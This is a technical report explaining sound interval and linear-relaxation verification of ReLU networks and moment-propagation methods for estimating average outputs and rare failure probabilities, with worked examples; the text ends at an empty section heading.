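# Soundness and accuracy in propagating distributions through neural networks

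## Two questions about a network: can it happen, and how often?

A neural network is a function that takes in a list of numbers and returns another list. People usually find out how a network behaves by running it on examples and looking at the outputs. Propagating a distribution instead starts with a description of a whole collection of inputs, such as the range of each number or an average and a spread, and works through the network one layer at a time to get a description of the outputs. One family of methods gives bounds, with a proof that no output in the collection lies outside them, while the other estimates averages and probabilities, which can be very close but come with no proof. Much of the interest in comparing the two comes from the safety concern that a network might do something harmful too rarely for any practical amount of testing to find.

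### What a network computes

In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) treats a network as a graph in which each node receives numbers from other nodes, performs one operation and passes on the result. In a feedforward network the graph has no loops, so values move only from the inputs towards the outputs. The nodes are usually arranged in layers, each receiving values from the layer before it.

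A neuron, the basic unit of a network, multiplies each input by a constant called a weight and adds up the products, often with another constant called the bias. It then applies a fixed non-linear function, the activation function, to the sum. The output is called the neuron's activation. The most important activation function here is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training adjusts the weights and biases, which stay fixed afterwards.

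With two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) and no biases, the whole function is

f(x) = W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁ x)),

where x is the list of inputs and each W is a matrix of weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, study networks of exactly this form. "MLP" stands for multilayer perceptron, the traditional name for a feedforward network in which every neuron reads the whole previous layer, and the number of neurons in a layer is its width.

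All the difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Each neuron is on for some inputs and off for others, so a thousand neurons allow up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of on and off. Without the ReLUs, the three matrices would multiply into one, and we could read what the network does directly from that matrix.

### A set of inputs or a distribution over them

The network y = ReLU(2x + 1) has one input and one neuron, so it is small enough to analyse by hand. If y sets the speed of a motor and speeds above 13 are dangerous, then the speed is dangerous exactly when x is greater than 6.

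Whether it can happen depends on which inputs are possible. If x always lies between −5 and 5, the output never exceeds 11, so it cannot happen. If x can lie anywhere between −10 and 10, it can happen, and the single input x = 7, which gives 15, is enough to prove it.

To answer "how often does it happen?", we need to specify how likely each input is, not just the range of inputs. If x follows a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then x exceeds 6 with a probability of about one in a billion. With a standard deviation of 2, the probability is about one in 740. The answer to "can it happen?" is an unhelpful yes in both cases, because a Gaussian gives every range of values some probability.

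If the event cannot happen for any input in the set, its probability is zero under any distribution that stays inside the set, but if it can happen, its probability could be almost anything.

For real networks, Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, state the first question in terms of a precondition φ and a postcondition ψ. A developer writes φ to specify a set of inputs and ψ to specify the acceptable outputs. The set of everything the network can produce from those inputs is f(φ), and a program called a verifier checks whether all of it is acceptable, written f(φ) ⊆ ψ. One of Albarghouthi's examples is an image of a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, each a number from 0 to 1. The precondition allows every pixel to change by up to 0.1, and the postcondition requires the network to give the same label as before.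 Another of his examples is a network that steers an aircraft away from intruders by scoring each possible manoeuvre and taking the one with the lowest score. If the intruder is slow and at least 55,947 feet away, and the aircraft itself is fast, the score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500. A single input that meets the precondition but breaks the postcondition, called a counterexample, is enough to refute the property.

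Nobody can test every allowed variation of 784 pixels, but a set guaranteed to contain all the outputs can settle the first question. If this set lies within the acceptable set, so does every real output, even if the containing set also includes points that the network never produces.

Such a set is little help with the second question. For inputs between −10 and 10, the outputs of the toy network lie between 0 and 21, and this range is compatible with dangerous outputs once a second or once a century. The second question calls for a probability. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, state it for a language model M, which reads a text and returns a token (a word or a piece of one). Given a distribution D over texts and a target token t, the task is to estimate

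Pr[M(x) = t] for x drawn from D.

If each input scores 1 when the network's output is bad and 0 otherwise, the average score is the probability of a bad output. Methods for estimating a network's average output, the problem Wu, Lecomte and colleagues address, are therefore candidates for estimating how often it fails.

Answering either question means trusting a choice that someone has made. For the first, a person has to choose φ and ψ, and Albarghouthi is among the researchers who think this is harder than the verification that follows. The choice is hardest for images and text. Individual pixels, as Singh and colleagues point out, have no clear meaning, so developers mostly use local properties, which cover only the neighbourhood of one example. For the second question, a person has to choose D, which can greatly affect the answer. In the toy network, doubling the spread of the input made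 the dangerous output more than a million times as likely.

### Sound, complete and accurate

For all but small networks, exact answers to either question are usually out of reach. Singh and colleagues note that checking robustness (that small changes to an input don't change the label) is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so every known algorithm can take time that grows very quickly with network size. Computing the exact average output is typically intractable too. Practical methods therefore approximate, and it matters a great deal what an approximation guarantees.

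A method is *sound* if its stated bound always contains the true value. The term comes from the analysis of ordinary software. Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation* defines an analysis as sound when every conclusion drawn from the simplified description of a program is true of the program itself. A method is *complete* if it can prove every true property of the kind it handles. For software in general, no automatic tool can be sound, complete and certain to finish. Complete methods do exist for ReLU networks. They translate the network into a system of constraints and solve it, but they are slow. Most verifiers that can handle large networks are sound but incomplete.

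Incompleteness shows up as *loose* bounds, which lie far from the true value, whereas *tight* bounds lie close to it. Albarghouthi gives the example of a network that computes x + (−x), so its output is always 0. If x is between 0 and 1 and the two terms are bounded separately, the first lies between 0 and 1, the second between −1 and 0, and their sum between −1 and 1. This bound is sound because it contains 0, but it is much too wide. The proof still succeeds if the acceptable outputs run from −2 to 2, but it fails if they run from −0.5 to 0.5, even though the network is safe.

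When a sound method fails to prove that a network is safe, the result is therefore inconclusive. The network may be unsafe, or it may be safe but the bound is too loose to prove it. Telling these cases apart requires a tighter analysis or a counterexample.

Testing, by contrast, can prove that bad outputs are possible, because one example is enough. It can't rule them out, because some inputs remain untested however many tests pass. Cousot calls debugging unsound for this reason. Singh and colleagues add that the untested inputs may include ones that are common once the network is in use.

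In this report, an *accurate* estimate is one whose error is small on typical cases, with no guarantee about any single case. For example, the main theorem of Wu and colleagues limits the squared error of their estimate averaged over networks with random weights, so the estimate could still be badly off for a particular network. It could also be off in either direction. If a behaviour's true rate is one in a million, an estimate of one in a thousand would cause needless alarm and one in a billion would give false reassurance, and a reader couldn't tell from the figure alone whether it was too high or too low. A sound upper bound can be wrong only by being too high. This makes it safe to rely on, but it may be too loose to be useful. For example, "the probability is at most 1" is a sound bound for every network.

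### What sampling can and cannot do

An estimate of how often a network fails has to compete with the simplest method there is, Monte Carlo sampling. Draw N inputs at random from the distribution, run the network on each, count the failures and divide by N. If the true probability is p, the result is right on average, and its typical error (the standard error) is

√(p(1 − p)/N).

Sampling is so hard to beat because the error in this formula doesn't depend on the network. The depth, the number of inputs and the arrangement of ReLUs affect only how much computation each run takes. But the error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many. For the average output of a network of width n and fixed depth, Wu and colleagues estimate that a mean squared error of ε² takes about 1/ε² runs, each requiring on the order of n² operations.

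For rare behaviour, the error matters in proportion to p, and that ratio is roughly 1/√(pN). Sampling works well when pN, the expected number of failures, is large, and badly when it is not. With a million runs:

| True probability | Expected failures | Standard error | Error relative to the truth | Chance of seeing no failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 1% | practically zero |
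| 1 in a million | 1 | 0.000001 | 100% | 37% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.001 | 0.00000003 | about 32 times the truth | 99.9% |

In the last row, sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero. About once in a thousand attempts it finds a failure, and then the estimate is at least one in a million, which is a thousand times too high. Wu and Hilton describe plain sampling with n inputs as bad at detecting probabilities below 1/n.

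Runs without a failure still give some information about the failure rate p. The chance of N such runs in a row is (1 − p)ᴺ, or about e^(−pN) when p is small, and this drops to 5% when pN reaches 3. So if N runs produce no failure, 3/N is an upper limit on p with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. A million runs without a failure put the limit at three in a million, which is 3,000 times the true rate of a behaviour that occurs once in a billion runs.

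Suppose people then use the network a billion times a day. A failure rate of one in a billion means about one failure a day, and a rate of one in a million means about a thousand. The million-run test could easily show no failures in either case. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take three billion runs without a failure, and a network whose true rate is one in a billion would fail at least once in such a test 95% of the time. Measuring that rate to within about 10% would take a hundred billion runs.

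The 3/N limit is also weaker than a sound bound. The procedure that produces it can give a limit that is too low up to one time in twenty. The limit also holds only for the distribution that supplied the test inputs, so it no longer applies if users behave differently from the testers or an attacker picks the inputs.

The one-in-a-billion figure for the toy network required no sampling. It follows from the weight, the bias, the threshold and a standard formula for the tail of a Gaussian. Wu and colleagues make a similar comparison for definite integrals, which can be approximated with random points but are computed far more efficiently with a closed formula, where one exists. No such formula exists for deep networks in general, and the estimating family of methods is based on the hope that a good approximation to one does.

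### Where the two families come from

Both families are older than their use on modern networks. The proving side begins with interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges instead of single numbers and which scientists have long used to track how measurement errors build up. Ramon Moore, a founder of the field, conceived interval analysis in 1958 while at Lockheed's research laboratories in California, according to the obituary *Ramon E. Moore (1929–2015)*. In 1977 Patrick and Radhia Cousot published abstract interpretation, a general theory of analysing programs through simplified descriptions of their possible states, such as ranges. Albarghouthi dates the first papers that verify neural networks with interval arithmetic to 2018. One root of the estimating side is Frey and Hinton's 1999 paper *Variational Learning in Nonlinear Gaussian Belief Networks*, which gives exact formulas for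 the mean and variance of a ReLU's output when its input is Gaussian. Frey and Hinton were training networks to pick out bars and depth in small images and to recognise handwritten digits, not studying safety.

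## How sound methods bound every output, and how loose the bounds become

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest sound method. It starts with a lower and an upper limit for each input, then computes limits for each neuron, layer by layer through to the outputs. The limits for a whole layer form a box with one dimension per neuron. More elaborate methods use shapes that fit better but take more computation.

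A small network makes it possible to compare them by hand. It computes the larger of two numbers x and y as

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y).

If x is larger, the ReLU outputs x − y and the sum is x. If y is larger, the ReLU outputs 0 and the sum is y. When both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so does the output.

### Interval bound propagation, layer by layer

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write each interval as a centre μ and a radius r, so that it runs from μ − r to μ + r. A linear layer with weights W and biases b changes them as follows:

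μ′ = Wμ + b
r′ = |W| r

Here |W| is the matrix of the absolute values of the weights. The centre goes through the layer like any other input. The radius is multiplied by |W| because a weight's minus sign flips the interval but doesn't change its width.

A ReLU is easier to handle using the interval's endpoints. It maps the interval [l, u] to [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)], and the same rule works for any activation function that never decreases.

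In the max network, both inputs have centre 0.5 and radius 0.5. The difference x − y has centre 0 and radius 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so it lies in [−1, 1], which the ReLU maps to [0, 1]. A second neuron carries y forward, also in [0, 1]. The last layer adds the two neurons' outputs, which gives centre 1 and radius 1. IBP therefore bounds the output by [0, 2], while the true range is [0, 1].

Each linear layer takes two matrix multiplications, one for the centre and one for the radius, where an ordinary run takes one. Covering every point in the box therefore takes about as much computation as running the network on two inputs. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) still lists IBP as the fastest and least precise method of its kind.

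The proof that IBP is sound goes by induction over the layers. Suppose the box before some layer contains every list of activations that the network can produce there. Each such list is the centre plus a deviation d, where the deviation dⱼ of neuron j is at most rⱼ in size. A linear layer turns it into Wμ + b + Wd, and entry i of Wd is at most Σⱼ |Wᵢⱼ| rⱼ in size, which is exactly the new radius. A ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so if v lies between l and u, then ReLU(v) lies between ReLU(l) and ReLU(u). In both cases the new box contains everything the network can produce after the layer. The first box contains all the allowed inputs by definition, so the last box contains all the outputs. (This assumes exact arithmetic. Rounding on a real computer needs separate care.)

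### The dependency problem

Both rules give the exact range of a single neuron over the box before it. The bounds become loose because the box records a range for each neuron but not which values occur together. This is known as the dependency problem. For example, the box allows the max network to output 2, even though y and x − y would both have to be 1, which would make x equal to 2.

The same problem caused the loose bound in Albarghouthi's example, where x − x came out as [−1, 1] instead of 0. One layer copies x into two neurons, and the next gives them the weights 1 and −1. The true effect of x on the output is 1·1 + (−1)·1 = 0, but IBP adds the absolute values and gets |1|·|1| + |−1|·|1| = 2.

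Combining layers before taking absolute values removes some of the looseness. To check that one label always scores higher than another, Gowal and colleagues subtract the two labels' rows of weights in the final layer, then bound the difference directly. This accounts for cancellation in the final layer, but not for cancellation that IBP missed in earlier layers.

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, use the same comparison to measure looseness. For a network of L linear layers with no activation functions, the smallest box that contains the outputs has radius |W_L ⋯ W₁| r, while IBP computes |W_L| ⋯ |W₁| r. They define *tightness* as the first radius divided by the second, so it is 1 when IBP is exact and close to 0 when IBP's bounds are much wider than necessary.

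Before training, a network's weights are random. In a two-layer network, an input affects an output through every hidden neuron, and each of these n paths contributes a product of two weights. The products have random signs and mostly cancel, so the size of their sum grows like √n, while the sum of their absolute values grows like n. The tightness therefore falls as 1/√n. With 500 hidden neurons it is about 0.056, so IBP's intervals are about 18 times too wide. ReLUs between the layers raise the tightness by a factor of about √2.

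Depth loosens the bounds even more, because the looseness multiplies across layers. Mao and colleagues prove that the tightness of an L-layer linear network is at most the two-layer value raised to the power ⌊L/2⌋. For six layers of width 500, the tightness is at most 0.056³, so the intervals are more than 5,000 times too wide.

Training can undo much of this, but only if it minimises the IBP bound as part of its objective. Mao and colleagues trained a small image classifier in several ways and measured the bound's tightness for very small boxes around the images. Adversarial training, which uses the worst altered images an attack can find and doesn't involve IBP, gave a tightness of 0.001 for small alterations and 0.007 for larger ones. Training on the IBP bound raised these figures to 0.803 and 0.977, but lowered ordinary accuracy from 81.2% to 63.0% for small alterations and from 69.3%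 to 42.2% for larger ones.

Their theory helps explain the loss of accuracy. IBP is exact for a two-layer linear network only if all the paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign, so that nothing cancels. This is very restrictive if no weight is zero. The overall effects of d inputs on d outputs have d² signs, and only 2d − 1 of them can be chosen freely. When d is 10, that is 19 of the 100 signs.

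### Three points that IBP cannot handle

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that no network can be designed for which IBP is always good enough, even for a dataset of three points on a line. The points −2 and 2 have a negative label, and the point 0 has a positive one. The specification requires every input less than 1 away from a point to get that point's label.

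The function 1 − |x| is positive between −1 and 1 and negative outside. As a network, it is 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). For inputs from −ε to ε, the true outputs run from 1 − ε to 1, so they are positive for every ε below 1. Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives each ReLU the range [0, ε] and bounds the output by [1 − 2ε, 1]. The lower bound is too low because it assumes both ReLUs can equal ε, which would require x to be ε and −ε at once. IBP therefore can't prove that the output is positive once ε reaches 0.5.

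Other networks do better, but none succeeds for every ε below 1. If one did, its output would be negative just to the left of −1 and positive just to the right, so by continuity it would be 0 at −1, and likewise at 1. Mirman and colleagues prove in their central theorem that, for any two inputs with the same output, some interval strictly between them has an IBP bound that contains this output. So some interval inside (−1, 1) has an IBP bound that contains 0, and IBP can't prove that the output is positive there, although it is.

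The central theorem is proved by induction over the operations that make up a network, and the key step is addition. In the example, the two ReLUs have the values (0, 1) at x = −1 and (1, 0) at x = 1. Both pairs add up to 1, which makes the output 0. The smallest box around the two pairs is a square, and its centre (0.5, 0.5) also adds up to 1, so a smaller box around the centre still contains the bad value. The rest of the induction works back from this smaller box to the inputs, where it gives the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, the same interval on which the attempted proof failed.

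*The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2022), the journal version, restates the main theorem more generally, showing that no way of building a non-invertible function makes interval analysis precise everywhere. A non-invertible function, such as |x| or practically any classifier, gives the same output for different inputs. The paper draws a paradox from this: for every dataset there is a network that classifies it robustly, but for some simple datasets interval analysis cannot fully prove any network's robustness.

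Vechev, Mirman and Baader prove in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that for every continuous function there is a ReLU network that approximates it as closely as desired and whose IBP bounds are also as close to exact as desired. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* extends this to many other activation functions. So IBP can prove the three-point specification up to a distance of 0.99 for one network and 0.999 for another, but no single network works for every distance below 1, as "fully" proving the specification would require.

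Suppose the points have alternating labels. Even if neighboring points are 2 apart, IBP cannot prove any network with one hidden layer robust within a distance α of every point when there are ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points or more. For α = 0.5, the proof is impossible with nine or more points.

These theorems are all about which networks exist, and training may not find the good ones. Tightness measurements are a better guide to networks trained in practice, where tightness is very low unless the training included IBP.

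### Zonotopes and linear relaxations

To avoid the dependency problem, a method has to track how neurons depend on shared inputs. A zonotope does this by giving each neuron a formula, which is a centre plus multiples of shared variables e₁, e₂, and so on, each between −1 and 1. If x lies in [0, 1], its formula is 0.5 + 0.5e₁, and the formula for x − x is exactly 0 because e₁ cancels. Geometrically, a zonotope is a sum of line segments, such as a parallelogram. A box is the special case in which every neuron has its own variable.

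Linear layers transform these formulas exactly, so all the loss comes from the ReLUs. A ReLU is *stable* if its input is always positive or always negative over the whole set. It is then linear and causes no loss. An *unstable* ReLU has an input v that can lie anywhere from l below zero to u above zero, so its graph has a corner that no linear formula can follow. A linear relaxation encloses the graph between straight lines instead. The upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u):

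ReLU(v) ≤ λ(v − l), with slope λ = u/(u − l).

The methods differ in the lower line.

- Zonotope methods use a parallel line, λv. The gap between the two lines becomes a new variable.
- CROWN, from Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, allows the lower line a slope of its own, typically 0 or 1. So does DeepPoly, which is mathematically identical.
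- The triangle relaxation uses both lower lines at once, 0 and v. Together with the upper line they form a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), the smallest convex shape that contains the graph.

If the input lies between −1 and 3, the slope λ is 3/4 and the shapes compare as follows:

| Relaxation | Lower bound on ReLU(v) | Upper bound on ReLU(v) | Enclosed area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box (IBP) | 0 | 3 | 12 |
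| Zonotope | ¾v | ¾(v + 1) | 3 |
| CROWN, DeepPoly | v | ¾(v + 1) | 2 |
| Triangle | 0 and v | ¾(v + 1) | 1.5 |

*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses the term "relaxation error" for the area between the lines and the true function. A smaller area doesn't always give a better final bound. The lower line v allows values down to −1, which a ReLU never produces and the box rules out. The best slope depends on the rest of the network, so a later version, α-CROWN, searches for good slopes by gradient descent. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line, so a poor search can make the bound loose but never unsound.

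CROWN works backwards from the output. To find an upper bound, it writes the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, then replaces each activation with its upper line if the weight is positive or its lower line if the weight is negative. The result is linear in the activations of the layer before. Repeating this step eventually gives a single linear function of the network's inputs. The largest value of that function over a box is its value at the centre plus the sum of each coefficient's absolute value times the radius of that input. CROWN takes absolute values only at this last step, so weights can cancel first, whereas IBP takes them at every layer. CROWN needs more computation because the lines for each layer require limits l and u for its neurons, and it obtains these by running the same backward procedure from every earlier layer.

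For the max network, x − y lies between −1 and 1, so the slope is ½ and

y + ReLU(x − y) ≤ y + ½(x − y + 1) = ½(x + y + 1) ≤ 1.5.

The zonotope calculation gives the same limit. With x = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and y = 0.5 + 0.5e₂, the output is 0.75 + 0.25e₁ + 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃, where e₃ is the new variable for the ReLU. This output lies between 0 and 1.5, so tracking the dependency removes half of IBP's error.

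Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, separate the looseness caused by the lines themselves from the looseness caused by requiring the lines to hold over too large a set. With the best slopes, the lines in α-CROWN add no looseness over a box of inputs to a ReLU layer. But the combinations of inputs that can occur may fill only a small part of that box. If they fill a ball in n dimensions, the corners of the surrounding box are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, which is 28 times as far in 784 dimensions. Chiu and colleagues reduce this second kind of looseness by requiring the lines to hold only over a closer-fitting set, which they get by passing the previous layer's set through the weights.

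### What convex shapes cannot capture

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that better lines can tighten the bounds only so far, because no method that relaxes each ReLU separately, as a function of its one input v, can give tighter bounds than the triangle. In the paper's experiments, even the triangle's bounds were only slightly tighter than those of faster methods.

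*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves that no finite ReLU network that computes max(x, y) has exact triangle bounds on every box. Replacing the network in the max example with another that computes the same function therefore wouldn't fix the problem. Exact bounds are possible for more functions when there is only a single input. For every piecewise linear function that only rises or only falls, some network computes it with exact IBP bounds. With DeepPoly or the triangle, this is also true of every convex piecewise linear function, such as |x|.

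The triangle fails on max(x, y) because it bounds the ReLU using only the difference x − y, without the value of y itself. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) showed that a relaxation of one neuron can be stronger than the triangle if it uses all the incoming values. In the max network, ReLU(x − y) is never more than 1 − y, since x is at most 1. Adding y to both sides gives an upper bound of exactly 1 on max(x, y). This calculation comes from *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024), which studies relaxations that treat groups of neurons together.

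Their main result is that these relaxations are also incomplete, however large the groups. The counterexample has two inputs between −1 and 1 and a first layer with two ReLUs, u₁ and u₂. The possible pairs (u₁, u₂) fill a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two spikes along the axes ending at (2, 0) and (0, 2). The remaining layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is never below 1 on this set. But any convex shape that contains the ends of both spikes also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the formula gives 0. So a method that passes a convex set from one layer to the next can't prove a lower bound above 0. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 makes the error 1,000 times as large.

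Analysing several layers together would solve this particular case, but not if the two halves of the network are separated by enough layers that merely copy their inputs. For any fixed share of the layers analysed together, short of 100%, Mao, Zhang and Vechev construct networks on which the error exceeds any chosen limit. They call this the universal convex barrier and have checked their proofs in the proof assistant Lean.

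They also prove that for every network and every convex input region bounded by flat faces, there is an equivalent network whose bounds are exact under the best layer-by-layer relaxation. The construction adds neurons that clip the output to its true range, so that range must be known in advance. This makes the construction useless as an algorithm, but it shows that multi-neuron relaxations can give exact bounds for some functions that the triangle relaxation cannot bound exactly on any network.

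### Exact answers and what they cost

In general, a verifier can get exact bounds by splitting the problem into cases. Branch and bound picks an unstable ReLU and separates the inputs that turn it off from those that turn it on. The ReLU is linear in each case, so its relaxation error disappears. The verifier then bounds each case with a fast method such as CROWN. If the bound doesn't prove the property, the verifier splits the case again on another ReLU. Once every ReLU in a case is stable, the network is linear there and a linear program gives the exact bound. The procedure is therefore complete, meaning that with enough time it ends in a proof or a counterexample.

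One split is enough for the max network. Where x is at least y, the output is y + (x − y) = x, and elsewhere it is y, so it never exceeds 1.

In the worst case, n unstable ReLUs lead to 2ⁿ cases. Mao and colleagues, in their study of IBP training, put the share of unstable ReLUs at about 1% for the networks and input sets that researchers usually test. A network of 10,000 neurons would then have 100 unstable ReLUs and up to 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰. The verifier can settle many cases early, so the actual number depends heavily on how tight the bounds are and which ReLU it splits first. Larger input sets make more ReLUs unstable and loosen the relaxation of each one.

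Tighter relaxations reduce the number of cases but make each one take more computation. In their work on multi-neuron relaxations, Mao and colleagues prove that the best layer-by-layer relaxation never needs more cases than a single-neuron one in the worst case, and give an example where it needs exponentially fewer. *(DNN)^2* (2026) develops tighter relaxations as an alternative to heavy splitting. It builds on an exact convex formulation of the whole network. This formulation can be exact because it does not go layer by layer, but it is too hard to solve, so the method uses a looser one.

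Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) applied *Reluplex*, an early exact verifier, to 45 networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs. Reluplex starts from a trial solution that may break some of the ReLU equations, repairs the broken equations one by one, and splits into cases only when repairs don't decide whether a solution exists. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) showed that this method fits the branch-and-bound scheme. Reluplex proved, for example, that the networks always report no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. But Zhang and colleagues note that, for a network of this size, it can take several hours to find the smallest change to one input that alters the result.

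Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, even for simple properties, because ReLUs can compute logical operations. With 1 for true and 0 for false, 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 1 if at least one of a, b and c is true, and 0 if none is. Using 1 − a for "not a", a network can check every clause of a logical formula and add up the results. Extra ReLUs can test whether each input is exactly 0 or 1. The total can then reach the number of clauses only if some assignment makes the whole formula true. An efficient exact verifier could therefore decide whether any such formula can be satisfied, a problem for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm.

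Newer work indicates that verification can be hard even for networks with few inputs. A network with d inputs, ℓ layers and n neurons per hidden layer divides its input space into at most about n^((ℓ−1)d) regions on which it is linear, and the simplest exact method checks them all. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove that no exact method can do essentially better in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the standard conjecture that satisfiability takes exponential time.

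Froese and colleagues prove that approximating a network's maximum output within any multiplicative factor, say ten, is also NP-hard. So unless P = NP, no fast sound method can keep its bounds within a fixed factor of the true maximum on all networks.

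## How moment and cumulant methods approximate the output distribution

Moment methods describe how likely different activations are, using a few summary numbers such as means and variances. They update these numbers at each layer to estimate the network's average output or the probability of a bad output. A box or a zonotope describes only which activations are possible.

The network max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y) is again small enough to work through by hand. This time, x and y are independent standard Gaussians instead of numbers between 0 and 1.

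### The mean and variance of one ReLU

Suppose a ReLU's input is Z = μ + σT, where T is a standard Gaussian, so Z is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let p(t) be the density of T at t, and Φ(t) the probability that T is below t.

The ReLU is on when T exceeds −μ/σ, which has probability Φ(μ/σ). Its mean output is the integral of (μ + σt)p(t) over that range. The μ part gives μΦ(μ/σ). For the σt part, the derivative of p(t) is −t p(t), so the integral of t p(t) from −μ/σ upwards is p(μ/σ). Together,

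E[ReLU(Z)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σp(μ/σ).

The same steps for the square of the output, with one integration by parts, give

E[ReLU(Z)²] = (μ² + σ²)Φ(μ/σ) + μσp(μ/σ).

Subtracting the squared mean leaves the variance. These are the formulas that Frey and Hinton published in 1999.

For a Gaussian input with mean 0 and variance 1, the mean output of a ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. The mean square is 1/2, so the variance is 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.341. Applying the ReLU to the mean input gives ReLU(0) = 0, not the mean output.

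In the max network, x − y has mean 0 and variance 2, so ReLU(x − y) has mean √2 × 0.399 ≈ 0.564. Since y has mean 0, max(x, y) also has mean 0.564. This calculation is exact and uses no samples.

### Why covariances matter

A linear layer turns the mean μ into Wμ + b and the covariance matrix Σ into WΣWᵀ. Both rules are exact for every distribution. The matrix Σ holds each neuron's variance on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of neurons elsewhere.

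*Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks* (Gast and Roth, 2018) keeps only the diagonal of the covariance matrix. Gast and Roth wanted to estimate in a single pass how reliable an image network's predictions are, with few changes to the network. After every layer, they replace the true distribution with independent Gaussians that have the same means and variances. For 1,000 neurons, this leaves 1,000 variances to update instead of about 500,000 variances and covariances.

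The max network outputs ReLU(x − y) + y. The first term has variance 0.682 and the second has variance 1. ReLU(x − y) tends to be smaller when y is larger, and their covariance is −0.5. The variance of a sum includes the covariance twice, so the output's variance is 0.682 + 1 − 1 = 0.682. Treating the terms as independent omits the covariance and gives 1.682.

This is the dependency problem again, but ignoring a dependency can make a variance too large or too small, whereas it can only make an IBP interval too wide. For x − x, the variances-only method gives a variance of 2 instead of 0. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) gives an example of a variance that is too small. A standard Gaussian input is copied into m neurons, and the next layer averages them. The average equals the input, so its variance is 1, but treating the copies as independent gives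 1/m. With 100 copies, the estimated standard deviation is 0.1 instead of 1, so an output above 3 would look practically impossible, although it occurs about once in 740 runs.

### Covariances after an activation function

To keep the covariances, a method must compute how an activation function changes them. Wright, Nakahira and Moura derived a general formula for Gaussian inputs in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (2024).

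This is easiest to understand through the Hermite polynomials, which begin 1, t, t² − 1, t³ − 3t. If T is a standard Gaussian, the product of any two different Hermite polynomials of T averages to zero. We can write h as a weighted sum of these polynomials, with t = (z − μ)/σ. The Hermite coefficient cₖ determines the weight of the degree-k polynomial and equals the k-th derivative of the neuron's mean output with respect to μ. For a ReLU, c₁ is Φ(μ/σ), the probability that the neuron is on.

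Now take two neurons i and j whose inputs have correlation ρ. Products of Hermite polynomials of different degrees still average to zero, while two of the same degree k give k!ρᵏ. Multiplying out the two sums therefore leaves

Cov(h(Zᵢ), h(Zⱼ)) = Σₖ cₖ(i) cₖ(j) Cov(Zᵢ, Zⱼ)ᵏ / k!, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

For two ReLUs whose inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, this is

ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) + ρ⁴/(48π) + …

The first term makes up 98% of the total when the correlation is 1/16. When the correlation is 1, the two neurons are effectively the same neuron, so the total is that neuron's variance, 0.341, and the first term is 0.25, or 73% of the total.

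In practice the series has to be truncated. Kuang and Lin avoid this by deriving closed formulas for several activation functions, including the ReLU, the step function and GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU defined as xΦ(x). They derive the GELU formulas first, then obtain the ReLU formulas as a limit, because GELU(λx)/λ approaches ReLU(x) as λ grows. Their formulas also cover layers that add a linear function of their input to the output, as the max network does. *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (2026) contains separately derived closed formulas for networks with one hidden layer, and *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2026) uses Kuang and Lin's GELU formula in place of the truncated series.

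The benefit of the closed formulas depends on how correlated the neurons are. In wide random networks, the correlation between two neurons is typically around 1/√n, where n is the width. Wu and colleagues conclude that the exact covariances would make little difference in such networks, and use only the first term of the series for pairs of different neurons.

### Where the error enters

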